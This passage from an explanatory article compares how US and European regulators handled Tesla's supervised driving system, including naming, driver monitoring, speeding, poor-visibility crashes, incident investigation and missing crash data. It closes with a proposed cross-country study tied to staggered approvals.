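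The Act makes a company responsible for how its authorised system drives, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for what the car does. It also restricts misleading marketing and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. The government planned to have the full regulatory system working in the second half of 2027, so it has no record to judge yet.

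ETSC wants something like those inspectors for the EU, which has no equivalent of the NTSB. After the two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise in the United States, the NTSB published how the driver monitor had failed. RDW says that Ford also holds an Article 39 approval, for hands-off driving on motorways in Europe. If a similar crash happened there, it is unclear who would investigate it or whether other countries would learn of the findings.

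### What each side caught

| Problem with Tesla's system | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading name | California objected in 2022. Tesla added "(Supervised)" in 2024 and later stopped using "Autopilot" to sell cars there | A Swedish official questioned the name in January 2026. Tesla changed it that autumn |
| Weak driver monitoring | NHTSA's investigation began in 2021 and led to the 2023 Autopilot recall | Tesla tightened monitoring before the EU vote |
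| Speeding | Drivers can choose modes that exceed the limit | Tesla cut the maximum offset from 50% to 10% |
| Glare, fog and dust | NHTSA has linked nine crashes to poor visibility | RDW tested in extreme weather but has published no detailed results |

European regulators got faster results on features that anyone can find by reading the manual or trying the car. They could insist on changes because Tesla needed their votes. American regulators found the faults that take millions of miles to appear, such as FSD's failures in poor visibility, but by then the software was in millions of cars. NHTSA has spent longer investigating those failures than RDW spent testing the whole system.

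Europe also benefited from the American approach, though American drivers and pedestrians bore the risk. ETSC could question RDW about red lights and glare because American drivers had already encountered both problems and NHTSA had made its investigations public. If every country had waited for proof, regulators would have had far less to ask about.

Neither side publishes the figures needed to judge how well drivers supervise the car. NHTSA's crash reports still lack mileage. RDW receives monthly data, but no regulator has published how often drivers fail to correct the car's mistakes, or how that changes over months of use. It is also unclear who is responsible for spotting patterns across Europe. When a Swiss official asked in July whether RDW would analyse data for other countries that recognised its approval, RDW answered that it would contact a country's authorities if a situation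 arose there. A rare fault might cause one crash in each of twelve countries, and each country might treat its crash as a single driver's mistake.

The staggered approvals offer an unusual chance to measure the system's effect. Researchers could measure how Teslas' crash rate changed in each country after it allowed the system, then compare that with the change over the same period in countries still waiting. They would count every crash, whether or not the system was on. National authorities would need to release monthly figures for the number of Teslas with the right computer, the distance they drove and their crashes. A yes vote on 15 December would soon leave no waiting countries to compare against, so the most useful data would be from 2026.
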